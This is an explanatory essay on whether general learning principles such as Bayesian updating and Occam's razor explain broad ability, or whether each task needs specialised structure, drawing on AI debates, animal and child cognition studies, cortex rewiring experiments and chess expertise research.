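# Does Broad Ability Need a Separate Solution for Each Task, or Do General Principles of Learning Suffice?

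## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A general learner is a system that can acquire skill at many different tasks, including tasks that its makers or its evolution did not prepare it for. Humans are the usual example. One person can learn to play chess, design bridges and write novels, although none of that person's remote ancestors survived by doing any of these things. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy disagree about what makes such breadth possible. Some hold that a few principles of learning, such as preferring simple explanations and revising beliefs on evidence, are most of what a learner needs for almost any task. Others hold that skill at chess comes mostly from knowledge and habits of thought that are useful for little else. On this view, a versatile person has built up a large collection of separate solutions.

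### What a separate solution would be

Whether each task needs its own solution depends on what "solution" means. It could be the learning procedure, the trained person or machine that results, or something inside that person or machine.

Suppose two sisters study with flashcards, going through the pack every evening and setting aside the cards they get right. Ana is learning Spanish vocabulary and Beth is learning the names of the bones. Their tasks have a *shared learning method*, meaning that the same procedure is used for both, but it produces separate knowledge for each. The tasks share nothing else, since that knowledge is in two different brains. If Ana learns the bones too, her two tasks also have a *shared model*, meaning one trained system (here, her brain) that performs both. Her Spanish still doesn't help her with anatomy. Then she starts Italian, and can guess the meaning of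 *notte* because she knows *noche*. Spanish and Italian now have a *shared internal mechanism*, meaning that she uses the same learned knowledge for both.

The same distinctions apply to machines. An engineer can run one training procedure afresh on each of ten tasks, producing ten unrelated programs, or can train a single program on all ten. The single program may itself contain specialised parts. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point to AI models that route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They attribute much of such a model's breadth to these specialised parts, although from outside it looks like one general system. *Task-specific structure* is anything that helps on one task or family of tasks and not on others, whether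 a piece of knowledge, a design choice or an internal mechanism.

We can look for shared mechanisms without examining the learner's internal workings by measuring *transfer*, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer ranges from near, between similar tasks such as learning Spanish and Italian, to far, between dissimilar ones. Chess lessons that improved a child's arithmetic would be an example of far transfer. Learning one task can also worsen performance at another. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this "negative transfer" in AI models that learn several tasks at once, when the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity or when training on one changes the parameters in a way that is bad for another. Ana may experience mild negative transfer when Spanish words slip into her Italian.

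### Inductive bias

A person whose first swan is white will probably guess that the next one will be white too, although this doesn't follow logically from what they saw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, uses this example in the essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) to introduce a definition from Tom Mitchell's machine learning textbook. Mitchell defines a learner's inductive bias as the assumptions that, added to the data, would let the learner's guesses be validly deduced. In the swan example, the assumption that all swans are the same colour would be enough.

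An earlier definition by Mitchell, which Gordon and Desjardins quote in a survey of the subject, is looser and more useful here. It defines inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, because a learner without it could record what it had seen but would have no grounds for expecting one thing over another.

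Some biases rule out solutions entirely. A statistician who fits only straight lines will never find a curve, however many data points there are. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts such restrictions with "soft" inductive biases, which allow every solution but favour some over others. The statistician could allow any curve but favour smoother ones, choosing a wigglier curve when the smoother ones fit the data poorly. This matters for general learning because a soft bias can suit a task badly without making it impossible to learn.

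*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on an idealised method of prediction, concludes that any learning procedure a computer can carry out, including the deep neural networks behind most current AI, must have restrictive inductive biases. If that is right, anyone defending general learning has to argue that one set of assumptions suits a great many tasks, because no learner a computer can run is free of assumptions.

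### Priors and Bayesian updating

Probability theory can express an inductive bias as a *prior*, the set of probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees the data. *Bayesian updating* then revises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well that hypothesis predicted the data.

Take a coin from a batch in which one coin in a hundred has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. The prior probability that it is two-headed is 1/100. It comes up heads five times running. To see what the probability should now be, imagine 3,200 coins from the batch, 32 of them two-headed and 3,168 fair, and toss each one five times. All 32 two-headed coins show five heads. A fair coin does so with probability 1/32, so about 99 of the fair coins show five heads as well. The coin in hand is like one of these 131, and 32 of the 131 are two-headed, which makes the probability 32/131,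 or about 0.24. In general, after *n* heads in a row and no tails,

probability of two-headed = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)^*n*)

and for ten heads this comes to about 0.91. Every further head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin, while a single tail would send its probability to zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps, which the imaginary coins illustrate. The first is to drop the possibilities that the evidence excludes. The second is to multiply the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so that they again sum to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before the evidence, it is still twice as probable afterwards.

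The rule needs a prior to start from, and a different prior gives a different answer. Here is the probability that the coin is two-headed for the batch just described, and for another in which only one coin in a million is:

| Heads in a row | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.51 |

Enough heads will convince both observers that the coin is two-headed. An observer who initially gave that possibility a probability of exactly zero would never believe it, no matter how many heads came up.

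In the coin example, the prior affects only the speed of learning, but a prior can also affect the direction. Yudkowsky imagines an urn of ten balls, some red and some white. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. An observer who knew that the urn began with five balls of each colour now gives the next ball a 2/7 chance of being red, because two of the remaining seven are red. A second observer believed that every ball had the same unknown chance of being red, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and now gives the next ball a 4/5 chance. Both gave red a probability of one half before the first draw and updated correctly on the same three balls, but they moved in opposite directions. A third observer, who believes that each ball had an independent 1/4 chance of being red, still gives the next ball a 1/4 chance and has learned nothing about the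 remaining balls.

A learner cannot escape the difficulty by treating all possibilities alike. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), a follow-up essay by Yudkowsky, considers a learner that gives equal probability to every possible sequence of observations. This learner never learns, because its prior makes four heads followed by a head exactly as probable as four heads followed by a tail, and the same holds after four thousand heads.

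Treating possibilities alike can also give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. Spreading belief evenly over lengths gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 1/5 for the same possibility. Some Bayesians have proposed ways of choosing between such answers. Others let each person choose any prior that obeys the laws of probability.

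### Occam's razor

The best-known proposal for choosing among hypotheses that fit the data is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. When every light in the house goes out, people suspect a power cut rather than a dozen bulbs failing at once. In formal work, the razor is a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Researchers often measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

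A sequence of numbers shows why the preference for simpler hypotheses has to come from the prior. Someone reads out 2, 4, 6, 8. One hypothesis is that the list continues through the even numbers, and another is that it repeats 17 forever after the 8. Both predicted the four numbers perfectly, so updating doesn't change their relative probabilities. If nearly everybody expects 10 next, it is because they gave the second hypothesis very little weight to begin with. A person who started with the opposite weights could apply Bayes' rule correctly and expect 17. The Stanford Encyclopedia states that only some of the priors that obey the laws of probability lead to Occam's razor.

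People disagree about whether the razor deserves its popularity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), grants that nearly everyone prefers simple theories but thinks experience flatly contradicts the hope that the truth is simple. Shalizi is more sympathetic to Kevin Kelly's proposal to treat the razor as a policy for inquiry. Kelly argues that someone who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reaches the truth sooner than someone who adds needless complications. Shalizi concedes that the theorems behind it still depend on somewhat unconvincing definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

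The philosopher John D. Norton raises a more radical objection in *The Material Theory of Induction*. A line of footprints on a beach, left, right, left, right, suggests one bird. Two one-legged birds hopping in alternation would explain it equally well, but we seem to dismiss them because one bird is simpler. Further along, dozens of tracks criss-cross the sand. The hypothesis with the fewest birds is still that one bird made them all, but hardly anyone would believe it. According to Norton, we decide both cases by knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. He takes every successful appeal to simplicity to be shorthand for local facts like these, and his earlier article, *A Material Theory of Induction*, concludes that "all inductive inference is local".

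The bird example shows that counting causes is a poor measure of simplicity, but it is weaker evidence against simplicity as a guide to inference. People had to learn from experience that flocks are common, and a defender of Occam's razor can reply that a preference for simple regularities helped them learn it. Norton would presumably ask which local facts made that earlier inference a good one. The two sides disagree about whether tracing inferences back in this way ever leads to a principle that holds everywhere.

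### The two positions and what would support them

Those who think shared principles suffice are making a claim about the world as well as about learners. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that data from seemingly unrelated fields share a good deal of structure, and that a single flexible learner that favours simple solutions can therefore solve a wide range of problems. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, maintain that Occam's razor and a general assumption that environments have structure are enough to prove that learning from experience works. According to The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called human brains "extremely general" but accepts that any finite system must specialise to some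 degree.

On the other side, Norton denies that universal rules of inference exist. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that memory, time and energy are limited, so a system that divides them among unrelated tasks has less for each, and a specialist with the same resources will usually do better. They regard human intelligence as specialised too, strong on what mattered for survival and weak on most other things, with blind spots that people cannot perceive.

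This disagreement arises partly because the two groups are discussing different levels of sharing, and they could both be right. Goldblum and colleagues mainly defend a shared learning method, one type of learner that can serve many different datasets, while Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue against a shared model. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge of a field, and they expect the builders of protein-folding programs to need less and less knowledge of proteins. But they argue that such a program will still fold proteins better if it does nothing else.

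A shared learning method, a shared model and a shared internal mechanism each need different evidence. The case for a shared learning method is stronger when one procedure reaches a high standard on very different tasks without being adjusted for each one, and weaker when success depends on parts that designers built for each task. To test the case for a shared model, researchers can compare one broad system with a set of specialists that have equal data and computing power. If a narrow program wins after a hundred times as much practice, the result is mostly evidence of the value of practice. Far transfer is good evidence for a shared internal mechanism, and so is finding the same components at work on different tasks. Breadth alone is poor evidence for such a mechanism, because a brain or program with enough capacity could hold many separate skills that don't help one another.

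## Human versatility as evidence for shared principles

The best-known argument for a general learning ability starts from the range of things that people do. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares people with a falcon and a whale. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Humans have no instinct for either, yet they have flown faster and gone deeper inside machines of their own design. Soares had made much the same case ten years earlier in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The argument has four steps:

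1. People master domains, such as chess and aircraft design, that did not exist while the human brain was evolving.
2. Natural selection therefore cannot have given the brain a dedicated program for each of these domains.
3. So a widely applicable ability to learn must do much of the work.
4. Brains are physical systems, so a machine could have such an ability too.

Some people add that this ability consists mainly of a few principles, such as Occam's razor and Bayesian updating. That claim doesn't follow from the four steps and needs its own evidence.

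Few people in this debate deny that machines could learn as wide a range of things as people do. MIRI argues that a computer can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any physical system, if certain versions of a thesis about computation hold. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) rejects most of what MIRI believes about general intelligence but agrees on this point, noting that machines that think like humans, namely humans themselves, have existed for millennia. Human genes almost certainly contain no instructions for building skyscrapers, since no distant ancestor's survival depended on building one.

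The weak point is the inference that people have a general ability because they lack a dedicated program. A brain with no inborn chess program might still have many older programs, such as ones for remembering places or guessing what a rival intends, that together happen to cover chess. MIRI calls this the "disparate modules" hypothesis and finds it implausible, given how readily people gain mastery in domains that were foreign to their ancestors. But if the hypothesis were true, people would also do well in new domains that the old programs happened to fit. To choose between the two views, we need to know how far human mastery extends and what produces it.

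### Whether people are general at all

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He thinks people play chess badly, for example, because their memory is too small to search through the possible continuations. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that, in theory, a system with an architecture like the brain's can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis finds it incredible that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well. He finds it even more amazing that people invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

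Two months later Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued at length against Hassabis. They write that Carlsen is the pinnacle of human adaptation to chess, yet a programmer can now quite easily create a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it. Many animals also do things people can't do well, such as navigating by echo. Goldfeder and colleagues accuse their opponents of circular reasoning for defining generality as the ability to do what humans do and then holding up humans as the model of it.

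This charge is partly right. Chess, bridges and novels are human inventions, and a game that nobody could learn would not have lasted. Any list of human pursuits therefore tends to make humans look versatile. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess doesn't remove this bias, because people invent games that suit them. The falcon and the whale are better examples, because people learned to deal with air resistance and deep-sea pressure, which nobody designed to suit human minds.

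The argument from versatility doesn't require humans to be good at everything, so Carlsen's defeats by computers are weaker evidence against it than they seem. MIRI claims only that people are much more versatile than, say, chimpanzees. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says that unaided humans cannot reach the level of the best chess programs, and treats generality as a matter of degree. Comparing species also largely avoids the circularity, although whoever chooses the tasks can still favour one species.

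Much of this disagreement comes from three different meanings of "general". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis means something weaker, an architecture that could learn any computable task given unlimited resources. Soares and Yudkowsky mean the ability to learn a wide range of things with the resources a creature actually has. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the kind he describes, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

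Neither the appeal to unlimited resources nor the tiny sliver of possible problems is much evidence about learning. Hassabis describes the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation a computer can. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory could do the same, and it learns nothing until somebody installs a program that learns, so this property can't explain why people learn more than chimpanzees. The sliver is small mainly because most mathematically possible problems have no pattern in them. If a telephone directory assigns numbers at random, no learner can do better than memorise it, so failing to find a rule in it is no sign of specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no single learning algorithm is best on every problem, but a general learner only has to cope with the problems that the world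 contains.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more interesting practical claim, that a protein-folding program does best if it does nothing else. They predict that a system that also folded laundry could match the specialist only by developing specialised parts inside. Their evidence is negative transfer and the success of AlphaFold, a program designed and trained specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one task can work very well, but nobody has tested whether a broad system with the same resources would have done worse. The exception for specialised parts also makes the prediction hard to refute. If a broad system did match the specialist, they could reply that it must have specialised internally, and checking that would require examining its workings.

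Their goal is closer to Hassabis's idea than the quarrel suggests. They propose that researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system would be a general learner in the sense used here. They also grant that humans can quickly learn a wide range of things, so the disagreement about humans is largely over whether the word "general" is too flattering, though there is a substantive disagreement over whether one trained system should do every job.

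### Many evolved mechanisms, or one general ability

Evolutionary psychologists argue that the mind consists mostly of modules instead of a general ability, an account that Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) describe and then criticise in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. Each module responds to one kind of input, quickly and without conscious effort, and draws only on its own store of information. On this view, natural selection works on conditions that recur over many generations, so it produces mechanisms for recurring problems, such as choosing a mate or catching people who take favours without returning them. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who founded much of the field, wrote that general mechanisms achieve their generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude".

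Their other argument concerns the problem of relevance, which philosophers call the frame problem. A newborn with excellent powers of reasoning and nothing else could do countless things at each moment, but it would have no reason to look for food rather than count the bars of its cot. It also couldn't tell when it had succeeded. A general-purpose reasoner would therefore never get started on the problems that matter for survival.

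Tooby later condensed the case into an "iron law" that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He argues that evolution produces intelligence by bundling many such "idiot savants", each brilliant in a different domain, so that the mind as a whole is intelligent about more things. Tooby admits that the bundle is hard to coordinate. The programs store information in different formats that have to be translated, and they can issue conflicting commands. He once experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, when he felt both a terror of falling and the need to keep moving to safety.

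The iron law seems right about strong assumptions. For example, a mechanism that detects faces very readily will also detect them in clouds. But when a soft inductive bias suits a task badly, the learner just needs more data or time. Tooby's essay gives no measurements of how large the trade-off is in brains.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, in a letter that Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball play is smart, for example, depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and can depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. Pinker argues that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers should expect "just better and better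 gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm.

This argument is based on the number of goals and environments, but the dispute is about methods. Pinker explains "using information" as performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These are the same whether a team is trying to win or lose, and they also apply to surgery and bridge-building. Someone who thinks broad ability comes mostly from shared principles could accept Pinker's definition and cite his explanation as a list of what the tasks share.

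Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a mind with nothing but general reasoning could not have evolved, but they think motives solve the frame problem without specifying solutions. A hungry child knows it has succeeded when the hunger goes away, and it can try crying for a parent, copying another child or making a plan. Natural selection could therefore favour any mechanism that helps satisfy hunger, however general it is.

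Chiappe and MacDonald also deny that the ancestral environment presented only recurring problems. Pollen from European sites shows that dense forest and cold steppe alternated irregularly over the past million years, and some changes between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. A creature adapted to one habitat would have done badly, so they think humans evolved mechanisms for dealing with novelty. The largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate, which is suggestive, but timing alone can't show what the extra brain was for. Other researchers connect the growth of primate brains with the demands of living in large groups.

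Experiments on animals give more direct evidence. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string and let ravens work out how to get it. A successful bird pulled up a length of string with its beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until it reached the meat. The solution came suddenly, soon after the bird first saw the problem, and ravens did not pull when the string held a rock or too large a piece of meat. In another experiment, pigeons learned to push a box, to peck at a toy banana, or both. When a problem required both skills, only the birds trained in both combined them and solved it.

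The ravens' separate movements may well be innate, as Chiappe and MacDonald point out, but the sequence was new. These birds apparently have specialised abilities and can, to some extent, combine them for a purpose that never arose during their evolution. That supports a compromise in which a general mechanism draws on specialised ones. Reading is a human example, because it joins the brain's systems for language and vision in a way that no ancestor needed. Children learn to speak without lessons, but learning to read takes them years of effort.

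Chiappe and MacDonald argue that the general mechanism in people is the part of working memory that holds goals in mind, directs attention and suppresses distractions. In one puzzle, people complete a pattern of shapes, and in another they move a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzles involve entirely different information and moves, but both require people to keep track of goals within goals, and scores on the two correlate at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Patients with frontal lobe damage sometimes understand an instruction but disregard it. They also score 20 to 60 points lower on a test of novel problems than healthy people with similar acquired knowledge.

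The effects of the damage make this good evidence for a shared internal mechanism, since a correlation between scores alone could have other causes. The mechanism seems to matter most at the start of learning. Chiappe and MacDonald cite work by the psychologist Phillip Ackerman in which measures of general ability predicted how well people did early in a task. The effect disappeared with enough practice, as long as the task stayed much the same. People may therefore use a shared mechanism to acquire a skill and then rely on something more specific to that skill.

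Cosmides and Tooby answer the problem of novelty by suggesting that people can label information as true only in a certain context, such as "John believes that the bridge is safe". This would let them explore imagined situations without corrupting what they know. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that this ability works on any subject and is therefore general. They make the same objection to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's proposed module for evaluating inferences in every domain of thought. If a module can cover every subject, the claim that the mind consists of modules no longer rules out general intelligence.

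### Learning from other people

Human versatility also depends on knowledge people get from others, which the discussion so far has left out. Hardly any engineer, for example, works out how to build a bridge from nothing. Chiappe and MacDonald date modern humans to between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then nobody played chess or did calculus. If the brain changed little over that period, the growth in what people can do came mostly from accumulated knowledge.

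Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, proposed that the human advantage begins with special skills for learning from others and understanding what they want, and that other abilities then develop as children absorb their group's knowledge. They contrasted this with the hypothesis that larger brains make humans better at all kinds of thinking. They reasoned that general superiority should give young children an equal lead in tasks about objects and tasks about other individuals, while specialised social skills should give them a lead only in the social tasks.

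They gave 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children were old enough to talk but years away from school. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested whether the participants could copy a solution, communicate with an experimenter or work out what somebody was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the proportion of correct responses for each domain as a whole and for some of the individual tasks:

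| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Inferring from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the general intelligence hypothesis. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a later study that used the same kind of test, mentions similar results for bonobos.

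Although their overall physical scores were equal, children did better than chimpanzees at the three tasks that required judging causes before acting, and worse at using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The physical and social tasks would then share a mechanism, which is closer to the hypothesis they reject. The social gap may also be less absolute than it looks. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person would mistakenly search for an object, as if they understood that the person had a false belief.

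The ages matter too, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a child of two and a half who equals them has most of her learning ahead of her. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* advises anyone assessing generality to ask how much a creature learns, but most of these tasks measured what the participants could already do. The exception was the demonstration task, in which the children did far better. The experiment is good evidence that humans have an early advantage in learning from others, but weaker evidence against a general ability that takes years to show its effects.

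If cultural learning explains most of human breadth, people share one method, learning from others, that gives them a separate solution for each task. This partly fits the argument from versatility, because the method applies widely. Individuals would also have much less need to be extraordinary discoverers, since thousands of people can each contribute a small improvement.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because somebody has to make each improvement and pupils have to do more than copy. An engineering student who could only reproduce her teacher's bridges couldn't design one for a river of a different width.

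### Whether the cortex is one kind of learning tissue

Another explanation of versatility is that all regions of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consist of the same kind of learning tissue, and their inputs determine what they do. If so, a brain can learn new things without a new type of mechanism for each. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on newborn ferrets.

Surgeons operated on young ferrets, damaging one of the regions that normally receive signals from the eye and cutting the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into this relay, so the auditory cortex received visual signals (*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*). When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular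 angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do, and the connections within their auditory cortex had come to resemble those of visual cortex (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*).

A further experiment tested whether the ferrets used this region to see. Researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual pathway on the rewired side barely affected how well the ferrets detected lights processed by that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect those lights but could still detect sounds, so the auditory cortex had been processing visual input.

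*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts the criticism that the rewired ferrets had degraded vision and were less able than normal animals to tell visual stimuli apart. Makin and Krakauer add that the behavioural test required the ferrets only to notice a light, so it did not show that they could use the new sensitivity to angles. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic circuits to begin with, and nobody knows whether the front of the brain, which has a different structure, could have processed visual input as the auditory cortex did. The original experimenters themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

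Makin and Krakauer also argue that no region of cortex takes on a truly new function, even in infancy. If young cortex could take on any function, babies who have a stroke around birth should recover well, but most have lifelong impairments. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, where language is usually stronger. In these children, language is handled by the matching areas on the right, which are also active during language tasks in healthy people.

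Blind people are a harder case. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, and in one study magnetic stimulation at the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer suspect that non-visual inputs, which sighted people also have in a weaker form, cause the activity. They also note that the stimulation could have affected other areas.

The two sides disagree partly about what would count as a new function. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a 2026 review, notes that Makin and Krakauer require a new input, a new local computation and a new useful role in behaviour. By that standard, a region that applies its old operations to a new sense has not reorganised. But those old operations matter to the question of shared principles, because if they serve both sight and hearing, parts of the cortex have a method in common. Makin and Krakauer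 grant this. The sceptics reject the stronger idea that any patch of cortex could learn any task. The ferret experiments provide little evidence for that idea, and even less about how people learn chess or engineering.

### From a general ability to a few principles

The evidence so far favours some general ability, supported by many specialised ones. The best argument for the further claim that this general ability consists of a few principles is that it may have evolved quickly. MIRI points out that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution. If a key part of general intelligence evolved in that period, there may be "a relatively short list of key insights" that would allow engineers to build it.

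The short time limits how much can have changed, but not how complicated the unchanged parts are. A programmer can give a phone a striking new feature by adding a few lines to its software, but only because millions of other lines already work. MIRI itself argues that the building blocks of general intelligence must have been present in chimpanzees, and perhaps in the mouse-sized common ancestor of humans and dolphins. An engineer starting from nothing would need those building blocks as well as whatever humans added to them. The addition could also have been better social learning, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or a larger working memory. MIRI presumes that general intelligence consists of a number of different faculties and their interactions, which would make it more complicated than two or three rules of inference.

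An example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* connects Occam's razor to broad ability, although the text doesn't mention the razor. Two people move to a new town. One memorises the routes she needs, and the other studies a map. The first may be quicker on her usual journeys, but the second can find her way anywhere in town. Fifty places make 1,225 pairs, so travelling between any two of them from memory would require at least 1,225 routes, while one map covers them all. A learner who prefers compact descriptions has a reason to choose the map, and this preference gives her a broader ability, including journeys she never practised.

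A learner can use Occam's razor and Bayesian updating to weigh hypotheses, but she still has to think of them. She also needs other ways to decide which problems deserve attention, keep her goal in mind while she works, and find out what other people know. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't say exactly what humans have that mice lack.

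A defender of the principles can reply that motives, memory and culture are only the brain's means of applying them. Working memory lets a person compare more complicated hypotheses, and culture provides more evidence. This position is reasonable, but human versatility is odd evidence for it. A mouse in a maze and a raven with a piece of string also generalise from experience. If the principles explain why those animals learn at all, they don't explain why people learn so much more.

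## Chess experts and the transfer of skill

Years of practice might give strong chess players a better memory or sharper reasoning, which should help with many other things, or it might give them knowledge of chess, which probably won't. Psychologists have tried to find out which by testing what players remember, and by teaching children chess to see whether anything else improves.

### What a master has learned

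In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) started from two findings by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Masters considered no more moves than weaker players, but they considered better ones. They could also look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly, which weaker players couldn't do.

Chase and Simon repeated the memory experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master put 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A master with a better general memory should have remembered the random positions better too.

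Chase and Simon's explanation was that people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but an item can be large. Anyone who reads English can memorise the letters of "elephant" at a glance, because they form one familiar word, while eight random consonants take some effort. They proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", in the same way. Five chunks of four or five pieces each make 20 to 25 pieces, so the master needs only an ordinary short-term memory.

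Chase and Simon timed the players to find the chunks. Pieces a player placed within two seconds of each other often defended one another or stood side by side. After a longer pause, the next piece was usually no more closely related to the last than chance would predict, so Chase and Simon treated long pauses as the boundaries between chunks. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three standard types, such as chains of pawns. In middle-game positions, the first chunk the master recalled averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner.

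The master also recalled more chunks, about eight per position compared with the beginner's five, which Chase and Simon had not expected. They suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps by working out where pieces usually stand, both of which would require knowledge of chess.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, too few to settle whether skill helps on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small. About 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, separate a good club player from a master. That difference goes with about one more correct piece on a random board, compared with about five more in a position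 from a real game.

This small advantage doesn't require a better general memory. A chess player who knows more patterns will find more of them on a scrambled board, just as a Scrabble player with a larger vocabulary sees more words in a random rack of letters. Experts in other fields seem to have the same advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies of musicians, programmers, athletes and others. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with memory for random material from the expert's own field, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished.

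A chess master's chunks are also very specific. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) tested players on mirror images of real positions. Every piece in a reflected position attacks and defends the same pieces as in the original, yet the players remembered the reflected positions less well. Gobet and Simon conclude that each chunk is a particular pattern on particular squares, and they support the usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 of them, roughly the number of words a college-educated adult knows. If some of this knowledge doesn't carry over even to a reflected chessboard, we shouldn't expect much of it to help with an unrelated task such as building bridges.

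Mathematicians show a similar pattern, although mathematics has far more uses than chess. Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, compared 115 experts with 109 novices of similar age and education. The experts remembered meaningful mathematical material better and were more creative in mathematics, but they were no more creative in general.

### Whether chess lessons help with anything else

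The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. People who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved less at estimating the areas of other shapes than at estimating those of rectangles. The theory predicts that near transfer will be common and far transfer rare. But it is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance what counts as an element, because chess and school mathematics both involve a little arithmetic and geometry, and almost any two tasks require attention.

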